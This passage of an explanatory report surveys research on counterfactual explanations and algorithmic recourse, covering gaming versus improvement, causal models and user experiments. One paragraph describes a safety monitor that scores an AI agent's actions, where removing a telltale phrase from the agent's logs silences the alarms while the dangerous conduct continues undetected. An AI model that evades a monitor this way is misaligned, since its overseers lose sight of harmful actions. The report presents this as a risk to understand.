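# Counterfactual explanations and the gaming of model inputs by human overseers

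## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what counts as gaming a model?

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a model's input that would have changed the model's decision. For example, a bank that screens loan applications with a statistical model might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Interest in these explanations grew quickly in the late 2010s. A lender can produce them without publishing its model, however complicated the model is, and people with no technical training can understand them and perhaps act on them. But the applicant may do something that raises her score without making her more likely to repay, and the bank employee who enters her details may do the same on her behalf. Researchers call this gaming the model, whether or not anyone cheats.

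### The search behind the sentence

The bank's model first computes a score, which is its prediction of whether the applicant will repay. The verdict follows from comparing the score with a cut-off. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out how to get from there to an explanation. Their own example is an applicant whom a lender refuses at an income of £30,000 and would have accepted at £45,000. To find that second figure, a program holds the trained model fixed and varies the input. Write x for the applicant's real data, x′ for a changed version of it, f for the model and y′ for the score she would need. The program then solves

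$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term penalizes missing the target score. The second, d, is the distance between the changed input and the real one. The program raises the weight λ step by step until the score is close enough to the target. The result is roughly the nearest input to the real one that gets the target score.

Finding the "nearest" counterfactual requires a common measure of distance, because dollars and years have different units. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature (an input such as income) by that feature's typical spread in the data, measured as the median distance from the median, and add up the results. Suppose a model gives one point for every $1,000 of income and two points for every year at the current address, with a cut-off of 60. An applicant with $45,000 and five years has 55 points. She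 could reach 60 with either another $5,000 or another two and a half years. If the typical spread is $15,000 for income and five years for time at an address, the first change has a length of 0.33 and the second 0.5, so the bank's letter mentions income. If the spread for time at an address is twelve years instead, the second length falls to about 0.2 and the letter mentions the address, though nothing about the applicant has changed. The calculation does not account for how hard she would find either change or whether it would help her repay.

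Wachter and colleagues tried the method on records of American law students, using a small neural network that predicts first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. With a cruder distance measure, the search returned impossible grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the spread-adjusted measure, it left earlier grades alone and changed the exam score, but for the two Black students among the five published cases, it also changed their race to white. A student could use such an explanation to contest the prediction, since it shows that the network's output depends on race, but couldn't follow it as advice.

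### From explanation to advice

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people both contest a decision and get a better one next time. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) concentrate on the second purpose in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. They define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering actionable inputs, meaning those the person can change. Their program searches only feasible actions and picks the easiest one that changes the decision. It can't change a person's age, remove a doctorate or suggest a fractional number of credit cards. The difficulty assigned to an action can depend on where a person starts, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th. If no feasible action works, the model offers that person no recourse. Otherwise, the person gets a list of options,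 such as going from five credit cards to three or reducing a debt from $3,250 to $1,000. "Algorithmic recourse" has since become the usual name for both this kind of advice and the ability to use it.

It is easy to move from explanation to advice without noticing. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates two questions that a refused applicant might ask: what profile would have got me the loan, and what actions would have given me that profile? A counterfactual explanation answers the first. Several methods answer the second by subtracting the applicant's real input from the changed one and presenting the difference as the change she should make. This assumes that she can change each feature without affecting the others.

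*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) shows how acting on one feature can change another. Suppose a lender's model uses income and length of employment, and a rejected applicant receives a letter stating how much more income she needs. If she moves to a better-paid job, her length of employment resets to zero, so she may be rejected again despite doing what the letter asked. If she stays in her job and waits for a raise, both features increase and she needs less extra income than the letter stated. The letter states a target income, and she has to work out how to reach it. Barocas and colleagues regard gaming as a special case of this gap between feature values and actions. The lender has one way of reaching the new value in mind, and there are usually others.

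"Actionable" also means less than it suggests. Ustun and colleagues use it for changes the person can make, and their search guarantees only that the model will then accept her. Several of the lists of changes they computed from a German credit dataset include getting a telephone, along with taking a smaller and shorter loan. In another dataset, they treated everything except age and number of dependents as changeable, and one of the changes listed for a 28-year-old raises the number of payments 60 to 89 days late from zero to one, which would not make anyone a safer borrower. Ustun and colleagues warn that a person who is likely to default could be harmed if the list gets her the loan without improving her ability to repay it.

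### Outcome and score, cause and effect

The bank cares about the outcome, usually written Y, which is the real quantity the model estimates. Here, Y is whether the borrower repays. The formula above uses the model's score, f, but not Y. Wachter and colleagues openly say that their method uses no knowledge of what causes what, and they compare it to describing a person's beliefs, which may have little to do with the facts. For example, if someone trusts an acquaintance because he is a Capricorn, it is true that she would not have trusted him had he been born under another sign, whether or not he is honest.

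*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) illustrates the difference with a hospital that wants to keep out visitors who have Covid. For visitors without a recent test, the hospital uses a model that predicts infection from facts such as symptoms and vaccination. The hospital turns one visitor away, and she learns that she would have been admitted if she had not had a cough. She takes cough drops, which stop the cough and lower her predicted risk, so the hospital admits her even though she is just as infectious as before. Getting vaccinated in good time would have lowered both her actual risk of infection and the model's prediction.

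In this example, vaccination is a cause feature, meaning an input that influences the outcome, so changing it can change the outcome. The cough is an effect feature, because the outcome influences it and suppressing it leaves the outcome as it was. Other inputs only share a common cause with the outcome, and changing those doesn't change the outcome either. It is still reasonable for the model to use the cough, since symptoms can be excellent predictors as long as nobody treats them just to change the prediction. Deleting every effect feature may therefore make a model much less accurate.

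Gaming means changing the score without improving the outcome, while improvement means changing the input in a way that also makes the outcome better. These definitions are informal, and a precise causal version requires more concepts, but neither depends on intention. The woman with the cough drops may be trying to deceive the hospital, or she may believe that it wants visitors who do not cough and be trying to comply. The borrower who gets a telephone because it was on the bank's list is gaming the model by this definition, even though he is acting in good faith.

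Often nobody involved can tell whether a change is improvement or gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, describe a software company whose hiring model counts contributions to open-source projects. Applicants find out and contribute more. This is improvement if writing open-source code makes people better engineers, and gaming if good engineers just tend to write more of it. Applicants would receive exactly the same explanation in either case, and the company would have trained its model on the same or nearly the same data.

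Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes a causal variant, distinguished by Manheim and Garrabrant, in which the measure and the goal are correlated without one causing the other, so changing the measure may not change the goal. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies the law to school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, but if a model used that number, parents would have a reason to buy books that no one reads. The paper's title is now the name of a field that studies classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better result. Hardt and colleagues too describe gaming as "not dishonest or against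 the rules".

The word "gaming" still implies disapproval, and Miller and colleagues point out that the disapproval usually comes from whoever runs the model. König and colleagues add that gaming may be justified where the model does something morally questionable. They oppose building it into advice for practical reasons. If a lender promises to honour advice that improves nothing, it commits itself to misjudging people. If it makes no promise, their effort may be wasted once the model changes. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, observe that most methods still aim only to change the prediction. In their example, this leads an applicant to open dummy credit-card accounts to raise her credit score.

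### The applicant and the people on the other side of the desk

Nearly all of this work focuses on the applicant, the person whom the model assesses and who reads an explanation of her own case. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort the people around a model into six roles. In their loan example, front-desk staff enter the data and pass on the result, senior staff set the rules for acting on it, and regulators may later examine the whole arrangement. In this report, "operator" covers both groups of staff and means anyone who feeds a model its inputs or acts on its outputs on behalf of an institution, such as a loan officer, a doctor with a diagnostic system or a judge with a risk score. An overseer is an operator whose task is to check a system and stop it when it goes wrong. In the loan example, Tomsett and colleagues expect the lender to worry about gaming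 by the applicant, while they describe the operator as someone who wants to enter the right data.

Operators are also a concern because they see many explanations. An applicant sees one letter, but a loan officer might handle thirty refusals a week, and if the same field appears in twenty of them, he has learned something about the model that no single applicant could. Barocas and colleagues warn that giving a person many varied explanations will eventually risk revealing the model, and an operator collects them just by doing his job. Applicants could match him only by pooling what they know. Ustun and colleagues mention a German campaign that tried to do this for the Schufa credit score through crowdsourcing.

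The operator also often controls what goes into the model. An applicant who needs a higher income has to earn more or lie. The officer has to decide whether overtime, a one-off bonus or a partner's wages belong in the income field, and the rules may allow him either answer. Income itself is probably a cause feature for repayment. The number in the field is only a record of it, though, and changing the record moves the score while the borrower's finances stay as they are. (Correcting a mistaken entry fits the letter of the definition as well, but it makes the prediction more accurate, and it is one of the uses that Wachter and colleagues had in mind. Nobody means that by gaming.)

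A borrower who games her way into a loan she cannot afford has to live with the debt, but a broker on commission is paid when the loan is approved. Any default comes years later, and someone else takes the loss. The broker may never find out which of his approvals went bad, so he will not learn from experience which changes were improvements.

An overseer can end up in the same position even when there is no applicant. Suppose a company uses a second model, called a monitor, to score each of an AI agent's actions for danger, and an overseer investigates the alarms. She learns that a certain alarm would not have gone off if the agent's log had lacked a certain phrase. She rewrites the agent's instructions so that the phrase no longer appears, and the alarms stop. If the phrase was a symptom of bad conduct, the conduct continues undetected, and a manager who judges her by the number of open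 alarms will think she is doing well.

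## When does following an explanation change the score but not the outcome?

A table of past applicants shows which features go together with a good outcome, but not what would happen to the outcome if someone changed one of those features. The difference between gaming and improvement depends on that effect. Researchers reason about it with a structural causal model, which is a list of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for every influence the model leaves out. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its direct effect turns the list into a causal graph. The graphs in this section contain no loops, so no variable influences itself, even indirectly.

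### Two ways to raise the same score

Miller and colleagues use a model with only three variables, and it fits their example of the software company. Suppose that practice (X) makes people better engineers, and that skill (Y) leads them to contribute more to open-source projects (Z). The company can see practice and contributions, and it wants to predict skill. With 0 as the average of each variable, the equations are

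$$X = U_X,\qquad Y = X + U_Y,\qquad Z = Y + U_Z$$

The three noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Practice is a cause feature and contributions are an effect feature.

The most accurate prediction of skill from the two features is their average, (X + Z)/2, because each differs from skill by the same amount of noise. The company uses this average as its score and accepts everyone who scores at least 0. Dropping contributions from the model would double its average squared error, from 0.5 to 1. In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) explain that features like contributions help because they carry information about causes the model cannot observe. Here the hidden cause is U_Y, which covers talent and anything else that makes someone more skilled than her practice would suggest.

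One applicant has X = −1 and Z = −1. Her score is −1, and the company rejects her. She can reach a score of 0 by raising Z by 2, for instance by splitting her old code into many small contributions. She can also reach it by raising X by only 1, because practice makes her more skilled and she then contributes more.

An intervention in a causal model replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Calculating its effect on a particular person takes three steps: estimating her noise terms from her data, replacing the equation, and recalculating everything with those noise terms. Here Z − X = 0, so U_Y and U_Z add up to 0, and the best estimate of each is 0. If she sets Z to 1, her score rises to 0, but her expected skill stays at −1 because Z does not appear in the equation for Y. If she sets X to 0 instead, Y rises by 1 and so does Z, which brings Z,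 her score and her expected skill to 0.

The score is accurate for the people in the training data. Among those who have X = −1 and Z = 1 without trying to influence the model, average skill is 0, because making so many contributions after so little practice is a sign of talent. The applicant who raises Z to 1 has the same X and Z, but her extra contributions don't reflect talent.

### The formal definition

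Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a classifier f brings about as

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y \text{ after people respond to } f\,\bigr] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y\,]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over the population. If I(f) is positive, the classifier gives people an incentive to improve. Otherwise, by this definition, it gives them an incentive to game. Miller and colleagues compare exposure to a classifier with a medical treatment, and I(f) is then the average effect of the treatment on the people who received it. They also define the same difference for people with one particular set of features. For the applicant above, it is 0 if she raises Z and 1 if she raises X.

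I(f) is a population average, so it can hide how individual applicants respond. If nine out of ten rejected applicants pad their contributions and the tenth practises more, I(f) is positive and the classifier passes. If nobody reacts to a classifier, its I(f) is 0 and it is classed as gaming, even though nobody has gamed anything. The version of I(f) for a single applicant is more useful for judging a single explanation.

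Even so, the definition improves on most earlier work. As Horowitz and Rosenfeld point out, standard strategic classification assumes that outcomes never change when features do, so every response counts as gaming by definition. They drop this assumption and also distinguish improvement from accuracy, since a model's predictions can get worse whenever outcomes change, even for the better.

### When gaming is the cheaper route

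Which route the applicant takes depends on how much effort each one requires. Raising X by 1 and raising Z by 2 have the same effect on the verdict, so raising Z is easier if a unit of contributions takes less than half as much effort as a unit of practice. If a unit of practice takes her 300 hours, padding her contributions is easier as long as each unit takes less than 150 hours.

The applicant changes only one of the two features here because the effort grows in proportion to the change. Avasarala and colleagues assume instead, as is common in this literature, that effort grows with the square of the change, so a small first change to any feature takes little effort. Under their formula for the best response, people change both features, and more of the rise in the score is gaming when the effect feature is easier to change. If the two features have the same effort factor, the applicant's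 expected skill rises by 80% as much as her score. If the factor for contributions is a quarter of the one for practice, the figure is 50%, and at a tenth it is 29%.

### Three searches for advice

The plain counterfactual search from the previous section treats the features as independent. It holds Z fixed while it changes X, so it finds that X would have to rise by 2, the same as Z. With the spread-adjusted distance of Wachter and colleagues, the search picks contributions (Z), because Z varies more in the population than X does, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the same change counts as a smaller distance. The company would then tell the applicant that two more units of contributions would have got her accepted. This is true, but if she acts on it by padding her contributions, she games the model.

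Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, replace the search for a nearby profile with a search for a cheap action. Write x for the applicant's features, A for a set of interventions, x_A for the features she would have once the effects of A have run through the causal model, and h for the verdict. Causal recourse is the solution of

$$\arg\min_{A}\ \text{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_A)\neq h(x)$$

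In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a bank lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. A plain counterfactual explanation is that she would have qualified with a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to her savings, which is enough to qualify. Karimi and colleagues calculate that this takes about half the effort of saving the extra $5,000. On a German credit dataset, they compared plain counterfactual advice with advice that accounts for such effects, for 50 people whom a model had rejected. The plain advice required 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another.

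Plain advice can also fail outright, as it does for the loan applicant who takes a better-paid job and loses her length of employment.

The causal model in this search covers only the features. In the software example, it includes practice, contributions and the effect of practice on contributions, but not skill. Causal recourse therefore accounts for the side effects of practice, but it still recommends whichever action changes the verdict with the least effort.

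Improvement-focused causal recourse, the method of König and colleagues, puts the outcome into the causal model and into the condition:

$$\arg\min_{a}\ \text{cost}(a,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(Y=1 \text{ after action } a \mid x)\ \geq\ \gamma$$

Here Y = 1 means a good outcome, and γ is the minimum probability of improvement that the advice must reach. The condition no longer includes the model's verdict. Changing anything other than a cause of Y takes effort and cannot improve Y, so the search recommends only changes to causes.

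In this example, a unit of practice costs 1, the plain search measures distance by cost, and the third search aims for an expected skill of 0. For the applicant at X = −1 and Z = −1, the three searches return the following.

| Cost of a unit of contributions | Plain counterfactual search | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused causal recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Raise Z by 2 | Raise Z by 2 | Raise X by 1 |
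| Between 0.5 and 1 | Raise Z by 2 | Raise X by 1 | Raise X by 1 |
| Above 1 | Raise X by 2 | Raise X by 1 | Raise X by 1 |

In the middle row, knowing how the features influence each other is enough to change the advice from gaming to improvement, but it is not enough when contributions are very easy to make. In the last row, the plain search happens to recommend the cause feature, but it recommends twice as much practice as she needs.

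An applicant whose expected skill is 0 has only an even chance of actually being that skilled, because her noise terms are estimates. A higher chance would require a larger increase in X. For a 90% chance, X would have to rise by about 1.9.

Someone who has improved also needs a score that reflects the improvement. The software applicant gets one, because her score equals her expected skill after any amount of extra practice. König and colleagues prove more generally that if no unmeasured factor influences several variables at once, changing the causes of the outcome does not alter its relation to the features. An optimal model therefore stays accurate for the people who make such changes. They derive from this that if a group's advice leads to improvement with a probability of 95%, a model with a cut-off of 0.5 accepts at least 90% of the group.

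### König's experiments

König and colleagues compared the three searches on four simulated populations, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a real person had acted differently. Two of the populations have three abstract variables each. In the third, experience and a degree cause programming skill, which influences activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The fourth imitates a Covid screening model, with causes such as vaccination and symptoms such as fever. They ran each comparison ten times with 200 people. The table gives the share of people whose outcome was good after they followed the advice, and the average cost of following it. Causal recourse aimed for a 90% acceptance rate, and the improvement-focused method aimed for a 90% improvement rate. Costs are comparable only within a row.

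| Population | Good outcome: plain | Good outcome: causal | Good outcome: improvement-focused | Cost: plain | Cost: causal | Cost: improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables, all features causes | 41% | 47% | 90% | 3.08 | 2.36 | 3.70 |
| Three variables, one feature an effect | 17% | 24% | 91% | 2.28 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| Programming skill | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1.34 | 0.10 | 10.38 |
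| Covid screening | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.61 |

The original models accepted at least 98% of the people who followed either of the first two kinds of advice. In the programming population, that advice was only to polish the GitHub profile, for example with more commits (saved changes to code), and nobody who followed it became skilled. The first row has no effect features, so gaming is impossible there, yet fewer than half of the people there who followed the first two kinds of advice had a good outcome. The searches that produce this advice stop as soon as the model accepts someone, which happens when her chance of a good outcome is about even.

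The zeros are partly due to the researchers' choice of costs. In the programming population, they set the cost of one commit at 0.0001 and the cost of one step in experience or education at 5, which is 50,000 times higher. With these costs, any search based only on the verdict will recommend commits. But the result is also zero in the Covid population, where every feature has the same cost per unit.

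König and colleagues also trained new models on the same data and checked whether they would accept people who had followed the advice. In the first three populations, the new models accepted 60% to 76% of those who had followed plain or causal advice, and 96% to 100% of those who had followed improvement-focused advice. König and colleagues conclude that improvement is the safer choice for the applicant. The Covid population was an exception, because the new models accepted nearly everyone who had treated a symptom but only 89% of those who had followed the improvement-focused advice. None of these models had been trained on data from people who had acted on advice, but König and colleagues tested that case in a smaller version of the Covid example. The original model's accuracy among people who followed causal advice fell from about 95% to about 5%, because it had correctly rejected most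 of them before and now accepted them while they were still infected. A model refitted on their data relied less on symptoms.

The main limitation is that the improvement-focused search had the true causal equations. König and colleagues also tested a version that needs only the causal graph and predicts an action's average effect among people with the same values for the features the action doesn't change. It did nearly as well in three of the populations. In the Covid population it reached 81% with a target of 90%, and 61% with a target of 75%. Nobody tested what happens when the graph is wrong, and in practice a lender or an employer rarely has a graph it can rely on.

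*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives an example of a feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome being predicted. Defensive drivers tend to own minivans, so an insurer's model gives minivan owners a better score. A reckless driver who buys one gets the better score but has as many accidents as before. The paper proposes leaving such changes out of advice but keeping them in explanations for auditors, who need to know that the model relies on minivan ownership. This separation is hard to maintain for an operator who both checks a model and handles its cases, because the same explanation serves both roles.

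Restricting advice to causes also assumes that the recipient will act on it in the world, but an operator can edit the record instead, such as the income field on a loan form. If he changes the entry for practice from −1 to 1, the applicant's score rises to 0 but her skill stays the same. For him, every input works like an effect feature, and changing it may take only a few seconds. Advice to raise a cause feature protects against gaming only if he needs evidence to enter the new value.

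### A model that reads only an effect feature

It would be convenient if the list of a model's inputs revealed whether it invites gaming. Miller and colleagues show that it does not. Suppose the company scores applicants on contributions alone, and that changing X by a and Z by b costs a person

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(C_{11}a^2 + 2C_{12}\,ab + C_{22}b^2\bigr)$$

The middle term describes how the two changes affect each other's cost. If C₁₂ is negative, raising both together costs less than raising each separately. Miller and colleagues scale the costs so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1, and each person chooses the a and b that maximize her new score minus the cost. The solution is a = −C₁₂ and b = C₁₁. Skill rises by as much as practice does, so I(f) = −C₁₂. The classifier therefore induces improvement whenever C₁₂ is negative, even though its only input is an effect feature.

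Suppose C₁₁ = 2, C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = −1. Raising contributions by 2 costs 2 on its own, but only 1 if the applicant also raises practice by 1, perhaps because a practised programmer writes code faster. She therefore practises more, and her skill rises by 1, even though the classifier doesn't use practice as an input. If C₁₂ is +1 instead, as if time spent on contributions came out of the time for practice, her best response to the same classifier is to practise less, and her skill falls by 1.

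School exams work the same way. A grade is an effect of what a pupil knows, and telling her that she needed five more points will make her study, as long as studying is easier than cheating. An explanation that names an effect feature can therefore lead to improvement. Whether it does depends on how hard it is to improve compared with gaming the feature, which the explanation does not show.

### Why improvement requires causal knowledge

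One might still hope to find a good classifier, or good advice, by analysing enough data. The three-variable example shows why this is not possible in general. Suppose that the arrows run the other way, so that contributing to open-source projects builds skill, and skilled people then practise more:

$$Z = V_Z,\qquad Y = \tfrac{2}{3}Z + V_Y,\qquad X = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + V_X$$

If the new noise terms are normal with variances of 3, 2/3 and 1/2, this model produces exactly the same distribution of X, Y and Z as the first one. The best score is still (X + Z)/2, and each applicant's plain counterfactual explanation is unchanged. But now the applicant who raises Z by 2 lifts her expected skill from −1 to 1/3, and extra practice is gaming. The company can't tell from data on past applicants, however much it has, which of the two models is correct.

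Miller and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They imagine a procedure that takes any dataset and cost function, and either returns a classifier that induces improvement or reports that none exists. Anyone with this procedure could find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph, given only which pairs of variables have an arrow between them. For one such pair, A and B, the steps are as follows.

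1. Declare B to be the outcome and treat all the other variables as features.
2. Choose a cost function under which changing A is free and changing any other feature costs more than a good verdict is worth. People who respond to a classifier will then change only A.
3. Run the procedure. If the arrow runs from A to B, some change to A raises the average of B, and a classifier that rewards this change induces improvement. The procedure has to return a classifier.
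4. If the arrow runs from B to A, changing A cannot affect B, not even indirectly, because the graph would then contain a loop. The procedure has to report failure.

Each arrow requires one run. The usual kind of data generally does not show which way the arrows point, so the procedure must have got its causal knowledge from somewhere else.

The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. Miller and colleagues show that this holds for a broad family of models in which noise is added, as it is here. The assumption can fail if the cause affects only how widely the effect varies. Several earlier papers took a shortcut by assuming costs that rise with the true improvement an action brings, and Miller and colleagues prove a similar result for this approach. Writing down such a cost function already requires knowing which actions bring improvement.

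The theorem concerns classifiers, but the same argument would apply to a program that gives advice. If the program always recommended a change that improves the outcome, or reported that there was none, one could make A the only changeable feature and infer the direction of the causal arrow from its answer. Miller and colleagues stress that they have not shown the task to be hopeless. An experiment can establish the direction, and sometimes common sense can, as with cough drops and Covid. The theorem rules out a method that uses only a trained model and its training data to produce advice that improves the outcome. Most counterfactual explanation methods use only those two inputs.

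### The same search, used for attacks

Computer security researchers had been running almost the same search for a different purpose. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, such as a photograph of a turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, wrote both searches as one formula, essentially the one Wachter and colleagues use. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared popular methods from the two fields. They identified conditions under which the methods are equivalent, and derived limits on how much their results can differ otherwise.

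Researchers disagree about how counterfactuals differ from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", though they thought that it often describes an impossible situation. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, hold that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in meaning, because people can make sense of a change in income but not of a change in thousands of pixels. Freiesleben names two other differences. A counterfactual must be the closest input with a different verdict, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. More importantly, the model must be wrong about an adversarial example but may well be right about a counterfactual. A classifier that recognized every handwritten digit correctly would have no adversarial examples, but any 3 would still have a counterfactual, the most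 similar image that the classifier reads as a 9.

This also explains why the same search tends to produce adversarial examples for image models and usable explanations for loan models. Training images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so a small change that alters the classification usually leads to a region with no training data, where the model is unreliable. A loan model has a few features with simple relations between them, so its counterfactuals more often resemble real applicants.

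Freiesleben's loan example is close to what an operator can do. A rejected applicant could have got the loan by claiming on the form to have two more pets than she did. The bank probably wouldn't ask for proof, and the claim would change nothing about her.

The argument from the perfect classifier does not carry over easily to such cases. Unlike the correct label of an image, an applicant's outcome depends on how she arrived at her features as well as on the features themselves. If contributions reflected skill without noise, a model that used only contributions would be right about every applicant who did not pad them, but anyone could still make it wrong by padding. In the original example, a score of 0 at X = −1 and Z = 1 is right for an applicant who reached those values through talent and wrong for one who reached them by following the company's letter.

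Freiesleben comes close to this view when discussing how to define the error without knowing the true label, and suggests treating adversarial examples as small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction. By that definition, the company's advice to raise Z by 2 is an adversarial example, even though the company meant it to help. Freiesleben adds that the definition requires knowing at least part of the causal graph, and that a causal model may be the wrong kind of description for pixels or sounds.

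## Do counterfactual explanations change what people believe and do in experiments?

A counterfactual explanation could lead an applicant to game a model knowingly, by showing her how to raise her score. It could also lead her to do so in good faith, if it makes her think the same change would improve the outcome the model predicts. Researchers have looked for both effects, mostly in short online experiments with members of the public.

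### Penthouses and pay

When people say that a runner would have won if she had taken a different painkiller, they usually mean that the one she took made her lose. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, suspected that people would read a similar causal claim into a counterfactual explanation of a model's prediction, although such an explanation describes only how the model responds to its inputs.

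In the first experiment, the researchers told 93 people in the UK and Ireland that a friend, Tom, wanted advice on raising his salary. The participants considered nine features. Two, an advanced degree and the sector Tom works in, plausibly affect pay. Four, expensive clothes, expensive haircuts, several skiing trips a year and a rented penthouse, are more likely to be effects of a high salary. The other three were a smart watch, an office plant and hours of sleep.

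The 30 people in the control group heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system using these features had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The remaining 32 also received a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had rented a penthouse. For each feature, everyone then rated from 0 to 100 whether employees with it tend to earn more, how confident they were about that, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary.

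People who saw the explanations gave higher recommendations than either of the other groups, while the prediction alone made no detectable difference. Ratings of who earns more rose when people saw the prediction, but adding explanations did not raise them further. The explanations apparently made people more inclined to think that renting a penthouse would help, without changing how much they saw a penthouse as a sign of high pay.

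Recommendations for the degree and the sector did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because they were already high. The difference came from the other seven features, most of which would be poor advice. Ratings for the penthouse and similar features were still fairly low, so few people can have been fully convinced. Tešić and Hahn estimated that the overall effect accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings, and they considered the experiment underpowered for such a small effect.

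The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from a trained model. Each of the nine changes, even buying an office plant, was enough to reverse the prediction on its own. This may have made the features look more powerful than real explanations would. Participants also only had to move a slider, which is much easier than actually renting a flat. But they were asked about Tom's salary, not the prediction, so they had no reason to please the system, and the experiment captures the belief behind gaming in good faith.

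### What a warning corrected

Tešić and Hahn then tried to correct the belief. Their second experiment repeated the three conditions of the first, each with and without a note, which made six groups of about 45 people (271 in total). The note for people who saw explanations said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with higher pay need not cause it, and that the explanations describe these correlations too. It appeared on its own page and again before the questions. The control group's note was a general reminder that correlation does not imply causation.

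Among people who did not see a note, explanations again raised recommendations above those of the group that saw only the prediction. The prediction alone also raised recommendations above the control group's, which it had not done in the first experiment. The note lowered the recommendations of people who saw explanations (p = 0.01, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 1% of the time if the note had no effect). Their recommendations no longer differed detectably from those of people who saw only the prediction. The paper does not give the size of this reduction on the 100-point scale, since it reports significance tests and charts but no group averages.

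The warning removed only part of the shift. In an appendix comparing all six groups, Tešić and Hahn show that people who received both the explanations and the warning still gave higher recommendations than either control group, including the one that had read the general reminder. The warning did not detectably change the ratings of people who saw only the prediction. It seems to have cancelled the effect of the explanations but not whatever effect the mention of an AI system had.

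The participants answered within minutes of reading the note, in a study that took less than nine minutes. A loan officer who sees the same note under every refusal might stop reading it. A warning is also only one of several possible remedies, and it can only correct mistaken beliefs. Someone who already knows that a telephone will not help him repay, but wants the loan anyway, learns nothing from it.

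### Learning to feed aliens

In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) built an online game to test whether explanations change behaviour as well as beliefs. The player looks after a pack of imaginary creatures and, in each of twelve rounds, chooses how many leaves of five plants to feed them, without knowing which plants matter. A trained model predicts a growth rate from the choice, and the pack grows or shrinks accordingly. After every second round, all players see a summary of their last two choices, and those in the explanation group also see what change to each choice would have given a better result. Kuhl and colleagues paid every player $3 and the five best in each experiment another $1.

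In the first experiment, growth depended on a combination of three plants. All 19 players without explanations ended with the minimum pack of two creatures. The packs of the 20 players with explanations grew, and were significantly larger from the ninth round on. These players were also better at saying which plants mattered, classifying 3.0 of the five correctly on average, compared with 1.9 in the other group. A second experiment with 43 people used a simpler rule with two relevant plants. Some players improved without explanations, but those with explanations were ahead from the fifth round on.

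The same team then compared two kinds of counterfactual in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022). One group received the closest input that would have given a better result, which is essentially what the search of Wachter and colleagues returns. The other received the closest such input found in the model's training data, a common way to make explanations plausible. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible version to teach more. They recruited 100 people and excluded 26, mainly for inattentive or repetitive answers. The 40 players with the closest counterfactuals ended up with larger packs than the 34 with plausible ones, although the difference was significant only in the last two rounds. One possible reason is that the closest counterfactuals differed less from what the player had just done, which made them easier to learn from.

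The closest counterfactuals seem to have helped players score higher without helping them understand the model better. When asked which plants mattered, these players classified an average of 2.85 out of five correctly, not significantly more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Players who saw plausible counterfactuals classified 3.2 correctly, which was better than guessing. However, the difference between the two groups was not significant, and both groups did better than chance on a second question about which plants did not matter.

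These studies can't be used to distinguish gaming from improvement, because the game calculates the pack's growth from the model's prediction. In terms of the loan example, the score is the outcome. If the model wrongly rated a diet as healthy, the creatures would still thrive on it. Kuhl and colleagues generated their training data from their own rule, which the model reproduced imperfectly. In the first study, the model accounted for about 89% of the variation in growth. They could also have checked each choice against that rule, but the game never used it. The game also had no effect feature, such as a shiny coat that a player could polish to make a sick creature look well. The results do show that people with counterfactual feedback can learn within a dozen rounds to move a model's output in the direction they are paid for, a skill they would need for both gaming and improvement.

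### What people learn about the model

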